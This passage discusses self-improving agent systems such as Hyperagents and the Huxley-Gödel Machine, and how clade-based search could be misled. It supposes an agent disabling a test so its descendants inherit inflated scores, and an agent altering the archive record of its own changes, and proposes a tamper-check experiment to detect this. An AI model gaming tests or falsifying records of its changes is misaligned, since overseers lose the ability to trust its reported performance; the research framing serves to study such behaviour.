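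Later systems allow more freedom. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a follow-up called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure itself editable and improves performance across several fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of each clade (an agent and its descendants). If an agent disabled a test and its descendants inherited the change, their inflated scores could make the whole clade look promising.

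Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the marker experiment on either system. A repeat would be most informative on a system with an editable modification procedure, provided the researchers kept a second copy of the archive out of the agents' reach. They could then compare the two copies to see whether any agent had altered the record of its own changes.
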